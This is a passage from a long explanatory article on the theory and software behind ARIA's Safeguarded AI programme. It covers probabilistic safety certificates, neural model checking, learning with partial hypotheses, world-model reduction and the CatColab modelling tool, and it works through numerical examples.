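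One certificate can also cover many models. Suppose engineers know only that the hourly probability q of a new fault is at most 1/3. The expected next value of 2^x is then (1/2 + 3q/2) × 2^x, which is at most 2^x. The limit of 0.78 per cent therefore holds for every such q, even if q changes each hour in response to earlier events. ARIA wanted this kind of guarantee. In other systems the bound may be looser than necessary, because the argument lets a fixed but unknown number vary from step to step. Liell-Cock and Staton designed their names to prevent such variation.

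### Training a neural network as the certificate

A mathematician can guess the certificate 2^x for a random walk, but guessing a good certificate is impractical for a machine with several interacting parts. Earlier software could solve for V automatically, but only if V and its expected next value were linear or polynomial. Abate, Edwards and colleagues represent V with a neural network because it can express many more kinds of function.

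The researchers train the network on sample states. The training penalises the network wherever it breaks one of the conditions, and also pushes down the bound on the probability of failure. A network with no penalties may still break a condition at a state outside the sample, so the researchers check it with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula about numbers or proves that there are none. The solver searches for a state that breaks a condition. If no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate. If the solver finds one, the researchers add this counterexample to the sample and train again.

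Suppose the sample for the faulty grid contains every state except x = 1, and training produces V(x) = x²/100, which would put the probability of a shutdown at no more than 9 per cent. V falls on average when there are two or more faults, but at one fault it rises on average, from 0.01 to 1/3 × 0.04, or about 0.013. The solver reports x = 1 as a counterexample, and further training might raise V(1) to 0.014. The new function would satisfy every condition and so prove the limit of 9 per cent, which was already true but which the first function didn't prove.

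Abate and colleagues tested two versions of this method, one that used the program's formulas during training and one that used only sampled states. On existing benchmarks, the first gave bounds tighter than or comparable to those of the best symbolic method, and the second matched that method in more than half the cases. Both also handled models that the symbolic method couldn't. The original paper came out in 2023, before ARIA's programme began, so ARIA funded the continuation of existing research. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach from systems that change in steps to systems that change continuously.

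### Why checking is easier than finding

Finding a certificate means searching an enormous range of functions for one that satisfies the conditions in every state, whereas checking one involves only that function and a single step of the system. The checker doesn't have to follow long histories, because the argument about expected values already covers them. In *Neural certificates*, Giacobbe (2025) bases his case for using machine learning in verification on this difference. A badly trained network wastes time, but it can't produce a false guarantee as long as the check is sound. Dalrymple's gatekeeper divides the work in the same way between an untrusted AI and a trusted checker.

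Dalrymple and his colleagues had in mind a checker of a few hundred lines, but the solvers that check neural networks are far larger. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls a mature neural network verifier a complex library that would be nearly infeasible to verify directly. Instead, the verifier can output evidence that a much simpler program can check.

Researchers have used a theorem called the Farkas lemma to make the results of a verifier called Marabou checkable. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For example, x ≥ 3 and −x ≥ −2 add up to 0 ≥ 1. The verifier only has to supply the weights, and anyone can check them by doing the addition. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, checking certificates about probability will also require formal libraries of probability theory, such as those for the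 proof assistant Rocq.

### Requirements about whole histories

Some requirements concern a system's whole history, such as the requirement that the frequency return to its normal band after every disturbance. Computer scientists write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. These requirements belong to a slightly larger class called ω-regular.

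Any requirement in this class can be reduced to pairs of sets of states, (A, B). Each pair requires the system to visit B infinitely often if it visits A infinitely often. To get the pairs, a program runs the system alongside a small automaton that tracks the requirement, such as whether a disturbance is still waiting for a response.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, presented the first supermartingale certificate for this whole class. Their Streett supermartingale is a function V that is never negative and behaves as follows:

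| Where the system is | What V does on average in the next step |
|---|---|
| In A but not in B | Falls by at least a fixed amount ε |
| In neither A nor B | Does not rise |
| In B | Anything |

Since V can't fall below zero, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is at most V/ε. The system therefore can't keep visiting A forever without returning to B.

For example, suppose the grid never shuts down and new faults can appear after engineers have cleared the old ones. Let A contain every state and B only the state without faults, and take V(x) = x. The number of faults falls by 1/3 an hour on average, so engineers take at most 3 ÷ 1/3 = 9 hours on average to clear three faults, and with probability 1 the grid returns to having no faults infinitely often. This certificate doesn't limit how many faults may build up between those times, so the operator needs the earlier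 certificate as well.

The 2024 paper includes an algorithm that finds a controller and its certificate together if both are polynomials and the system is simple enough. The certificate shows only that a requirement holds with probability 1, but later versions also give lower bounds on probabilities below 1.

Some systems meet a requirement with probability 1 and still have no Streett supermartingale. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) uses a casino that lends money to illustrate how hard it can be to prove that a system meets such a requirement. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. Whenever the gambler is in debt, the casino switches to a coin that gives the gambler a (1 − δ)/2 probability of winning. The casino wants to know whether every gambler will eventually be in debt for good.

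The answer is yes, with probability 1. Fair betting always leads to debt eventually, and each time there is a fixed chance that the gambler never gets out. If δ is 0.1, a gambler who owes $1 becomes solvent again with probability 0.9/1.1, or about 82 per cent, so about 18 per cent of falls into debt are final. But the average time before a gambler with money falls into debt is infinite, because a few lucky gamblers stay solvent for extremely long periods. A Streett supermartingale would have to fall by a fixed amount for every step spent solvent, which is possible only if the average number of such steps is finite.

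Abate and Ichtchenko solve the problem by splitting the proof into two parts. One shows that the system eventually enters certain regions, and the other shows that it has a positive chance of staying there. By combining this split with earlier certificates for each part, they obtain the first complete method for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every such system that meets an ω-regular requirement with probability 1 has a certificate, and for smaller probabilities there are certificates with bounds arbitrarily close to the true value. The result, which ARIA partly funded, guarantees that a certificate exists, but engineers still have to find it.

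### Certificates from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It usually also estimates a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from each state, with later rewards counting less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this function already contains a Streett supermartingale, given the right rewards and some conditions on the strategy.

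In one of their two designs, the program earns 1 point for every step it spends in B or in a region from which it will never visit A or B again. A reward n steps away counts γ^n, where γ is slightly less than 1. If the system is sure to enter such a region in n steps and stay there, its value is γ^n/(1 − γ). The certificate is the gap between this and the highest possible value:

W = (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ).

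With γ = 0.9, W is about 5.2 when the system is seven steps away, about 4.7 when it is six steps away, and 0 on arrival. The program works only if the regions that are permanent in this sense are known in advance. The other design avoids this requirement by giving penalties in A and rewards in B, but it needs a limit on the average number of visits to A before the next visit to B.

The researchers tested both designs in a maze of 20 by 20 cells, where each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. They wrote eight requirements, such as reaching a certain region while avoiding holes. For each one, they compared a strategy that met it with probability 1 and a strategy that met it with a lower probability. Their check accepted the certificates for all eight good strategies and rejected those for all eight bad ones. PRISM, an established tool that calculates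 the probabilities directly, confirmed the results. In the example with the holes, the bad strategy had a 45 per cent probability of success.

They calculated the value functions exactly, by solving linear equations, instead of learning them. Nobody could do that for a large system. A neural network would have to learn the values, and a solver would have to find the network's errors. Abate and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no method yet existed for learning supermartingale certificates for ω-regular requirements from data. Researchers could already train networks to bound the probability of failure, and they had a theory for richer requirements, but they hadn't combined the two for random systems.

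### Neural model checking of hardware

Giacobbe's team had already combined them for computer hardware, which is simpler because it involves no probabilities. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train a neural network as a ranking function, whose value must fall every time at certain steps, not just on average. An automaton monitors for violations of a requirement. If the value falls every time the automaton enters a state that would have to recur forever in a violation, and never rises in between, no violation is possible.

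Their example is a buffer that fills with seven packets, empties and fills again. To prove that the buffer is full infinitely often, they use a ranking function equal to one plus the number of clock cycles until it is next full. Its value is 8 when the buffer is empty and 1 when it is full. A second function does the same for the next time the buffer is empty.

The researchers trained small networks, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, on random simulated runs. They then rounded the networks' numbers so that the solver could handle the network and the circuit in the same arithmetic. The benchmark had 194 tasks based on ten standard designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The neural method completed 180 tasks. The better of two commercial tools completed 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC completed 117 and 57 respectively.

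For one of the largest versions of a delay circuit, the neural method took three and a half hours, including 13 minutes of training, while every other tool ran out of time. But conventional tools finished each version of a serial transmitter within four seconds, and the neural method took up to half an hour. It failed on all ten versions of a display controller because training got stuck. Checking the network is easier than solving the whole problem from scratch, but it took longer than training on 97 per cent of the tasks.

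The 2024 method could prove only that something good keeps happening. A proof that something bad never happens usually needs an invariant, a set of states that includes the starting states and that the system can't leave. The team's 2025 paper, *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues), adds one. The invariant is the set of states where the new network's output is at or below a cut-off, and inside it the output serves as the ranking function.

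They also replaced the usual way of training networks with an integer linear programming solver. The new method starts with no data and a linear function, gathers counterexamples from failed checks, and adds neurons only when needed. The new benchmark had 634 tasks based on eleven designs, again with a limit of five hours per task. Linear functions alone were enough for 48 per cent of the tasks, and the full method completed 87 per cent.

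| Tool | Bad things never happen (206 tasks) | Good things keep happening (219) | Both combined (209) | Total (634) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural method, 2025 | 190 | 192 | 172 | 554 |
| nuXmv | 206 | 180 | 154 | 540 |
| rIC3 | 196 | 110 | 129 | 435 |
| ABC | 206 | 78 | 96 | 380 |
| Neural method, 2024 | not applicable | 172 | not applicable | not applicable |

The neural method's total is only slightly higher than nuXmv's, and nuXmv did better on the simplest kind of requirement. The neural method's main advantage is speed on the combined requirements, where it was at least a hundred times faster than the best alternative on 43 per cent of the tasks. With a limit of 56 seconds per task, it completed as many of them as nuXmv did in five hours. All the other tools ran out of time on 18 per cent of the combined tasks. The 2025 comparison left out the commercial tool that had come second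 in 2024.

### SAINT, quantitative predicate logic and ULTIMATE

Abate's ARIA project, SAINT (Safe AI ageNTs), aims to certify AI agents when engineers have several possible models of the agent or its surroundings and the requirements may change. It builds on what *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls neural proofs. Each consists of a proof rule, which lists conditions such as "never rises on average", and a certificate that meets those conditions.

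SAINT also plans to combine solvers with statistical guarantees called "probably approximately correct". Suppose a system is too complicated for a solver, so engineers check a certificate's conditions at 5,000 states chosen at random and find no violations. If the conditions failed in more than one state in a thousand, the chance of finding no violations would be less than 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. The engineers can be more than 99 per cent confident that the conditions fail in at most one state in a thousand. This is weaker than a proof, because any remaining violations may be in the unusual states where accidents begin.

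Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey's quantitative predicate logic applies at an earlier stage, when the controller is being trained. In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, which gives little guidance for training. Suppose a controller must discharge at least 10 megawatts when the frequency is low. Outputs of 4 and 9 megawatts both break the rule, so ordinary logic treats them the same. If the logic instead assigns them shortfalls of 6 and 1, training can reduce the shortfall step by step.

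Deciding how to combine such numbers is difficult. If a controller misses two requirements by 6 and 1, the shortfall for "both hold" could be 6, the larger of the two, or 7, their sum. Using the larger number makes training work only on the worse failure, while using the sum makes it work on both. "For every input" causes a similar problem, because training normally reduces the average error over a set of examples, while verification concerns the worst case. The existing research is saturated and fragmented, according to ARIA's description of the project, so the two plan a single logic linking the training of a network, its verification and the requirements of the machine it controls.

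Komendantskaya and Atkey also work on Vehicle, a language for stating what a neural network must do and passing the statement to training and proof tools. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues have used it to verify the safety of a simple autonomous car that a neural network steers with imperfect information in a random environment. Vehicle is separate from the new logic, but it shows how such a logic would be used to connect a proof about the network to the safety of the whole car.

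Radu Calinescu's ULTIMATE framework at the University of York combines probabilistic models of different types. For example, a model of battery failures may run in continuous time, while a model of the controller's decisions runs in discrete steps and includes choices with no assigned probabilities. The controller model uses the probability that a battery is unavailable as an input, which the battery model supplies. If the controller's decisions also affect how fast the batteries wear out, each model requires a result from the other, and the software has to find values that fit both.

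Calinescu's team also wants the framework to handle systems that can only be partly observed, and to estimate probabilities from data using both frequentist and Bayesian methods. If 3 of 1,000 batteries failed last year, a frequentist estimate is 0.3 per cent, with a margin of error. A Bayesian estimate combines the same data with what engineers believed beforehand, which helps when a new type of battery has little track record. The project covers checking such models and automatically designing controllers for them. Giacobbe and Abate's certificates start from an existing model, so they depend on work like this for their probabilities.

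### The largest systems so far

The difficulty of certifying a system depends much more on how many quantities affect each other than on how many states it has. The function 2^x works for the random walk whether the grid shuts down at 10 faults or at a billion, and some of Abate's certificates cover infinitely many states. But if each quantity can take ten values, three quantities have 1,000 combinations and twenty have 10^20, which is too many for any sample to cover. The solver's formulas also grow with the number of quantities.

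The largest systems certified in these tests are vastly smaller than frontier AI models. The largest hardware designs that the neural method has certified are versions of single modules, such as a display driver, a temperature reader or a serial transmitter. Giacobbe and his co-authors describe these designs as "standard textbook level" and leave industrial-scale designs to future work. The largest random system used to test the new temporal certificates is the maze, which has 400 cells. The automata have at most seven states, so there are at most 2,800 combinations of cell and automaton state.

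ARIA has funded work to increase these sizes. Giacobbe also works at Zeroth Research, a new non-profit in Birmingham that is developing software to generate and check such certificates. Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, an appeal for donations to Zeroth, lists £1,168,007 from ARIA, about a third of what ARIA had set aside for the first year of the whole theory strand. According to the appeal, the team's biggest challenge is that difficulty grows with each added quantity. One possible solution is to certify the parts of a system separately and combine the results, as Capucci and Myers do for Lyapunov functions. Giacobbe's team plans to try this for hardware.

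## Two projects from learning theory and complexity science

A certificate covers only the world model someone has written down, and the larger the model, the harder the certificate is to find and check. ARIA also funded two teams from outside category theory and verification whose research relates to these limits. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, studies how a program can learn about a world that none of its hypotheses describes completely. Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex studies how much detail a world model can lose and still make the same predictions.

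### Hypotheses that cover part of the world

Most guarantees in learning theory assume realizability, which means one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. A machine in the physical world can rarely meet this assumption, because the world is far more complicated than the machine. The assumption also causes problems when two learners interact, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. A strategy that does well against every strategy on a list may not be on the list itself, so a learner that expects only listed strategies is unprepared for an opponent as good as itself.

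Dalrymple funded Kosoy's team at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, to develop a theory in which one hypothesis is true but may leave parts of the world unspecified. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) gives the example of a moving car. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a second from now, but they don't determine whether the driver brakes. A partial hypothesis lists the positions the car could reach without assigning probabilities to the driver's choices.

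In each round, the learner sees a situation x, predicts a set P of possible outcomes, and then sees the actual outcome y. If h(x) is the set of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ P ⊆ h(x).

A prediction is overconfident if it leaves out what actually happens, and underconfident if it includes something that the true hypothesis rules out. Both count as mistakes, because if only overconfidence counted, a learner could avoid mistakes by always predicting that anything can happen.

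Suppose a machine displays 0 or 1 in each round, and the learner has three hypotheses:

- Even rounds always show 1, and odd rounds can show anything.
- Even rounds always show 0, and odd rounds can show anything.
- All rounds can show anything.

The learner predicts {0, 1} on odd rounds, which is always correct, and on the first even round. Suppose the machine shows 1 on that even round, which rules out the hypothesis that even rounds show 0. The learner then predicts {1} on even rounds. If even rounds do always show 1, its only mistake was the underconfident prediction on the first of them. If all rounds are open, that prediction was correct, and the learner makes its only mistake when an even round first shows 0, after which it goes back to predicting {0, 1}.

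A learner's mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make in N rounds, under any hypothesis and any outcomes that hypothesis allows. In this example the best possible bound is 1, however large N is. No learner can guarantee 0, because even rounds might always show 1 or always show 0, and any prediction for the first even round is wrong in one of those cases.

### Three kinds of mistake bound

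Kosoy proves that for any class of hypotheses with finitely many outcomes, as the number of rounds N grows, the best possible mistake bound stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N, which means the learner may be wrong in every round. In classical online learning, where every hypothesis names a single outcome, only the first and third cases occur.

The √N case exists because the learner gets no feedback when it is underconfident. Suppose there are 100 types of round, each occurring 100 times in a row. One special type, unknown to the learner, always shows 1, and the others can show anything. If the learner predicts {1} after seeing only 1s from the current type, an opponent can show 0, which is a visible mistake. If the learner keeps predicting {0, 1}, the opponent can keep showing 1, and all 100 predictions are mistakes if this is the special type. The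 opponent can therefore force at least 99 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

Kosoy's algorithm for such cases takes a weighted vote among the hypotheses that no observation has contradicted and predicts an outcome only if the hypotheses that allow it have enough weight. A hypothesis gains weight every time the learner's prediction would have been underconfident if that hypothesis were true. The learner can't detect these mistakes, but it can count how many it would have made under each hypothesis.

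The same three kinds of bound were already known for apple tasting, a problem in which a learner gets feedback only when it predicts "yes". Kosoy explains the match by showing that every apple-tasting problem can be translated into an ambiguous one with exactly the same best bound.

The theory still requires one partial hypothesis to be exactly true, and it allows no noise. Kosoy's first attempts to remove the requirement suggested that the classical methods don't work. Her optimal algorithm also considers every possible set of outcomes in each round, or over a million sets for 20 outcomes. It is therefore useful mainly for proving what can be achieved.

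In her announcement of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy said she wanted a notion of a partial model that didn't depend on the agent's goals. She hopes to explain how a program could learn about different parts of the world separately and combine what it has learned, much as ARIA hopes that separate teams could each model part of a grid. She reported unpublished results showing that her measure of difficulty behaves well under some ways of splitting a class of hypotheses.

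### Infra-Bayesian regret bounds

"Infra-Bayesian" is Kosoy's term for learning and deciding with credal sets instead of single distributions. Her recent papers use "robust" for the same thing. A model assigns a credal set to each action, and after each action nature may pick any distribution in the set, even in response to what the agent did earlier. The agent's regret over T rounds is

regret = T × V − expected total reward,

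where V is the highest expected reward per round that an agent who knew the true model could guarantee. Suppose one schedule for charging batteries earns £50 an hour and another earns anything from £40 to £90. V is then £50, and an agent that earns £48,000 in 1,000 hours has a regret of £2,000, even if the other schedule would have earned £90,000. But several models can be true at once. If the agent's list also contains the true hypothesis that the second schedule earns at least £80, a low regret against that model requires earning close to £80 an hour.

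The main result from the time of the grant is a general theory of such bounds, presented in Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). It builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary models. Roughly, the coefficient measures how much reward an agent may have to give up in a round in which it learns too little to tell its models apart. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always either earn well or learn something useful. Appel and Kosoy define a version for credal sets and derive upper and lower bounds on regret from it. The bounds don't quite meet, but they are close enough to determine when regret can grow as T raised to a power below one, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

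They also improved two known bounds. For robust reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, the bound on regret over T episodes now grows like √T instead of T^(2/3), so a hundredfold increase in episodes raises it tenfold instead of about 22-fold. For problems with linear rewards and constraints, the bound now grows with the dimension of the model class instead of the square of that dimension. The earlier bound for linear problems comes from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), which Kosoy had circulated in May 2024, before ARIA chose its teams.

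These guarantees differ from the one Dalrymple wanted for a power grid. Low regret limits the total loss over a long run, but the agent may lose a lot early on while it learns. In the reinforcement-learning result, every episode starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. A grid operator can't accept a few blackouts while an agent learns, and some damage is irreversible. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for donations, Kosoy lists such "traps" among the problems for a further extension of the theory.

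### After the grant

ARIA has not published a reason for closing the project, and Kosoy's colleagues give none in their reports. Another organisation, AshGro, held the ARIA contract, and ALTER employed Kosoy as its subcontractor. At the end of 2024, ALTER reported substantive progress but didn't know whether its contract income, which came mainly from ARIA and the research organisation RAND, would continue after October 2025. The first theory contracts were due to end just before then. The contract therefore most likely expired without being renewed, though it is unclear which side decided against renewal.

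By mid-2025 Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). ALTER reported that it had found new support and that Gergely Szucs, one of the four people on the ARIA project, had left to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment. According to the undated appeal, CORAL had spent about $400,000 over the previous year, with funding from ARIA and four other sources. Kosoy was asking for money to hire a third researcher but received none.

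Appel and Kosoy hadn't tried to make their algorithms fast. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which a computer can achieve a regret of about √T in a reasonable time. In this case, actions and outcomes are points inside balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating an action to the average outcome. In a simpler version of their method, which has a weaker bound, the agent keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible. It picks the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, repeats it for a block of rounds, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have a fast solution.

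### When hidden states can merge

Kosoy's hypotheses leave out what the learner can't know, while Rosas looks for what a world model can leave out because it makes no difference. In *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), the model is a simulation in which engineers test an AI before deploying it. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which couldn't tell a computer's signals from those of a real body. Similarly, an AI under test sees only the outcomes of its actions. If two simulations give the same probabilities for outcomes after every sequence of actions, no AI can tell them apart, however intelligent it is. Engineers can therefore choose whichever suits their purpose.

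Rosas and colleagues represent a world model as a transducer, a machine with hidden states. It takes in an action, produces an outcome and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Two hidden states can merge if, for every action, each combination of outcome and next group of merged states has the same probability from both states. Computer scientists call this relation bisimulation.

For example, a substation may be working or have a fault in its cable, its fan or its switch. Each hour, a working substation has a 1 per cent chance of developing each fault, and engineers have a 50 per cent chance of repairing an existing fault, whichever it is. An observer sees only whether the power is on or off. The three faults look the same and have the same chance of repair, so they can be merged into one state. The model then has two states, "on" and "off", with a 3 per cent chance of going from on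 to off each hour and a 50 per cent chance of going back. Every sequence of on and off has the same probability as before.

This is a map from a detailed system to a simpler one, like the map that averages two towns in Libkind and Myers's theory. If a bound on the probability of a long power cut holds for the two-state model, it also holds for the four-state model.

### The smallest predictive model

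Now suppose that engineers repair a broken switch with a probability of only 1/4 an hour. The cable and fan faults still merge, but the switch fault needs its own state, so the model has three states. An observer can't see which fault has occurred and has to infer it from how long the power has been off. When it first goes off, the switch is to blame with probability 1/3, and the chance of repair in the next hour is

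2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

After a second hour without power, the switch becomes a more likely cause, and the chance of repair falls to 39 per cent. After a third hour it is 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards 25 per cent.

The states of a predictive model contain only information available from the past. In the smallest such model, two histories of actions and outcomes lead to the same state exactly when, for any future sequence of actions, each sequence of outcomes has the same probability after both histories. Researchers in computational mechanics, the branch of complexity science that studies how much of its past a process has to store to produce its future, call this model an ε-transducer.

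For the substation with equal repair times, the groups are "on" and "off". With the slow switch, every length of power cut leads to a different prediction, so the smallest predictive model has infinitely many states, while the model with hidden faults needs only three. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging all equivalent states in any predictive model of a process produces the process's ε-transducer. The ε-transducer therefore shows everything an agent could learn about its surroundings from its actions and their outcomes.

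### What a smaller model costs

Merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible model, because it can combine only states that behave identically. A state is also redundant if, for example, its predictions equal the sum of two other states' predictions minus those of a third. Practical algorithms can remove all such redundancy, which gives the fewest states, but some hidden states may then have negative "probabilities". The outcomes still have the right probabilities, but a simulator can't draw a hidden state whose probability is −0.2, and an auditor can't say what such a number means. This is a serious drawback for ARIA's plan, which relies on human experts to audit the world model. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest model with ordinary probabilities.

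Investigators may also want to run a model backwards, for instance from a simulated blackout to the states that led to it. They can do this exactly only if, once the later state is known, the probability of the earlier one depends on no action except the one taken between them. Models without actions, such as the substation model, always meet this condition, but many models with actions don't. For those models, investigators can still calculate which starting states were likely, but the calculations may not form a model that reproduces the same outcomes.

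The choice of outcomes matters for safety too. If engineers merge every pair of states that look the same to the AI, they may merge one in which a hospital has power with one in which it doesn't. To prevent this, they have to include the harm among the outcomes, even if the AI can't observe it.

The theory also requires exact equality, so the faults would no longer merge if their repair probabilities were 0.50 and 0.49. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate merging to future work. To give a safety guarantee, engineers would need to bound the error from approximate merging.

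A later paper, *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025), examines how to simplify a model by splitting it into parts. A robot on a grid of 20 by 20 cells can be in 400 positions, but one module can track its column and another its row, with 20 states each. Boyd and colleagues, who include Rosas, develop measures that show when a large model can be split like this and which modules can be merged again without changing the visible outcomes. The theory so far covers only networks in which no output affects later inputs, which excludes, for example, two regions of a power grid that influence each other.

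### Whether other teams used the results

The peer survey asked the teams whether they used each other's results, but the answers are confidential, so the public evidence consists of papers. These show contact between the teams but little reuse of results. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas and colleagues thank Kosoy and Matteo Capucci for discussions and feedback, and cite a 2019 post by Kosoy, written five years before the programme began, as one source for the idea of grouping histories. The paper also cites work on a related kind of machine by Filippo Bonchi, who leads another ARIA project, and two members of Sam Staton's team.

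The clearest follow-up work comes from the original researchers. Kosoy wrote the 2026 paper on fast algorithms with Pathak, her colleague at CORAL, and three of the five people who wrote the paper on modules had written *AI in a vat*. Outside the programme, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David have studied a setting close to Kosoy's, in which each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable answers and the learner has to guess any one of them. This suggests that other learning theorists find the question worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that they used her results.

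Kosoy's work had no obvious place in the gatekeeper plan because her agents learn their models while they act, whereas the plan has people write and audit the world model before anyone proves a controller safe. Rosas's reductions fit the plan better because engineers could apply them before searching for a certificate. Giacobbe and Abate's teams would be natural users, since smaller models are easier to certify.

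## From theory to software

ARIA's theorists were supposed to give the programmers a single document to work from. ARIA calls it a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages in which people, and later AI systems, will write world models, specifications, controllers and proof certificates. Myers was originally going to combine the work of all the theory teams in it, but the job became smaller when ARIA narrowed the theory strand in November 2025. Baez reported on Azimuth that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write about 300 pages by September 2026.

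Ammann expects the definition to contain an exact meaning for every expression, the operations for joining models, a storage format that supports version control, and a library of theorems about which properties of the parts carry over to the whole. It should also allow almost any set of states, requiring only that the set be σ-compact, which roughly means that a sequence of closed, bounded pieces can cover it. The real line qualifies because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover it.

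In a July 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Alignment with Awakening*), Dalrymple said he still expected the document in September. No complete version appears to be public as of early December, and the Topos Institute's blog had announced none by 9 November. The closest substitute is the 2025 paper by Libkind and Myers, which explains how to join and compare models but does not specify how to store them or check proofs.

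Under ARIA's software call, the programmers were to start in June 2025, before the theory was finished. Their first task was to work out with the theorists what the software must do, and after a year ARIA would decide which teams should continue. Dalrymple said in the interview that useful tools should exist by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes, but that there was nothing yet for world modelling that anyone could "go and play with". That is true of the full language, which includes uncertainty and proofs, but people can already use some of its pieces. The most developed is CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling tool.

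### CatColab: from a drawing to a simulation

CatColab runs in a web browser, and several people can edit a model at once. Evan Patterson of Topos announced it in October 2024. Patterson (2024) explained in *CatColab* that the tool aims to let people use modelling languages from category theory without knowing category theory.

A CatColab user begins by choosing a modelling language, such as Petri nets, database schemas or causal loop diagrams (in which arrows marked plus or minus show what increases or decreases what). *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) explains that each language has a theory, which determines what a user may declare. The user's declarations form a model, and an analysis turns the model into a program. For databases, the theory provides for tables and columns, the model describes particular tables, and an analysis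 could produce the SQL commands that create them. Users can also add an instance, which for a database is the data in the tables.

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) follows a small example. The user picks causal loop diagrams and declares two variables and two arrows:

Prey → Predator (plus, "feeds")
Predator → Prey (minus, "eats")

More prey means more predators, and more predators means less prey. The user then opens a second model with the variables Grass, Rabbit and Fox, and imports the first model into it twice. The rabbit is the predator of grass in one copy and the prey of the fox in the other. The copies join at the shared Rabbit variable, so the new model has four arrows although the user drew only two. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes a release that lets the software also draw a summary of how the copies connect, which helps once a model has dozens of components.

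The model so far has signs but no numbers. One of CatColab's analyses uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of predators and prey. The user supplies a growth rate for each variable and a strength for each arrow. If grass grows at a rate of 2, rabbits and foxes each decline at a rate of 1 when they have no food, and every arrow has strength 1, the equations are

G' = G(2 − R)
R' = R(G − F − 1)
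F' = F(R − 1)

CatColab solves such equations numerically and plots the result. Here the plot would look wrong, because the first and third equations imply that (GF)' = GF, so the amount of grass times the number of foxes grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time, forever. The modeller has forgotten that grass competes with itself for space. Adding a minus arrow from Grass to Grass with strength 1/2 changes the first equation to G' = G(2 − R − G/2), and the populations then settle at 2, 1 and 1.

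The first diagram followed all the rules of its language, so the software did not reject it. Only someone who knew about meadows could see that an arrow was missing.

CatColab joins models using DoubleTT, a type theory by Owen Lynch. A type theory is a formal language with rules for which expressions fit together, so a program can reject those that don't. In DoubleTT, a user can define a graph as a set of points and a set of edges, then require two graphs to have the same points. The result is a graph with edges in two colours. Importing the predator–prey model twice works the same way, with Rabbit as the shared part.

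### What CatColab can check

The main quantitative analyses produce simulations, and only one of the analyses in this table checks a safety property:

| Analysis | What the user supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra | Causal loop diagram, rates, starting values | One predicted course |
| Mass action | Petri net, rates, starting amounts | One predicted course |
| Random mass action | Petri net, rates, starting amounts | One random run |
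| Reachability | Petri net, starting tokens, a state to look for | Whether the net can get there |

Suppose an electricity company has one repair crew and two substations, A and B, that must never be under repair at the same time. The engineers draw a Petri net with the places "crew free", "repairing A" and "repairing B". Each event moves one token from "crew free" to one of the repair places, or back. The net starts with one token and no event changes the total, so there can never be tokens in both repair places at once. This is easy to see in such a small net, but an engineer would need the software to check it in a net with hundreds of events.

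The random simulation gives much weaker evidence. If 1,000 runs pass without a blackout, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the probability of a blackout is below about 0.3 per cent, which is 3,000 times the one-in-a-million limit in the grid example. Dalrymple said in the interview that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. He wants a world model that can answer questions such as whether somebody can prove that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1 per cent. The release notes up to v0.6 describe no way to calculate such a bound, represent a credal set or check a supermartingale certificate.

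Cuffaro's work shows how gaps in the theory can hold up the software. He wanted CatColab to run simulations in Decapodes, an existing package for physics equations in the programming language Julia. His example, the Klausmeier model, describes water w and plants n on a dry hillside:

w' = a − w − wn² + downhill flow
n' = wn² − mn + spreading

Here a is rainfall and m is the rate at which plants die. The plants take up water at the rate wn², so the water model and the plant model have to share the variables w and n. A first attempt in 2024 ran into trouble because CatColab could not handle instances whose operations have several inputs, and could not glue instances together.

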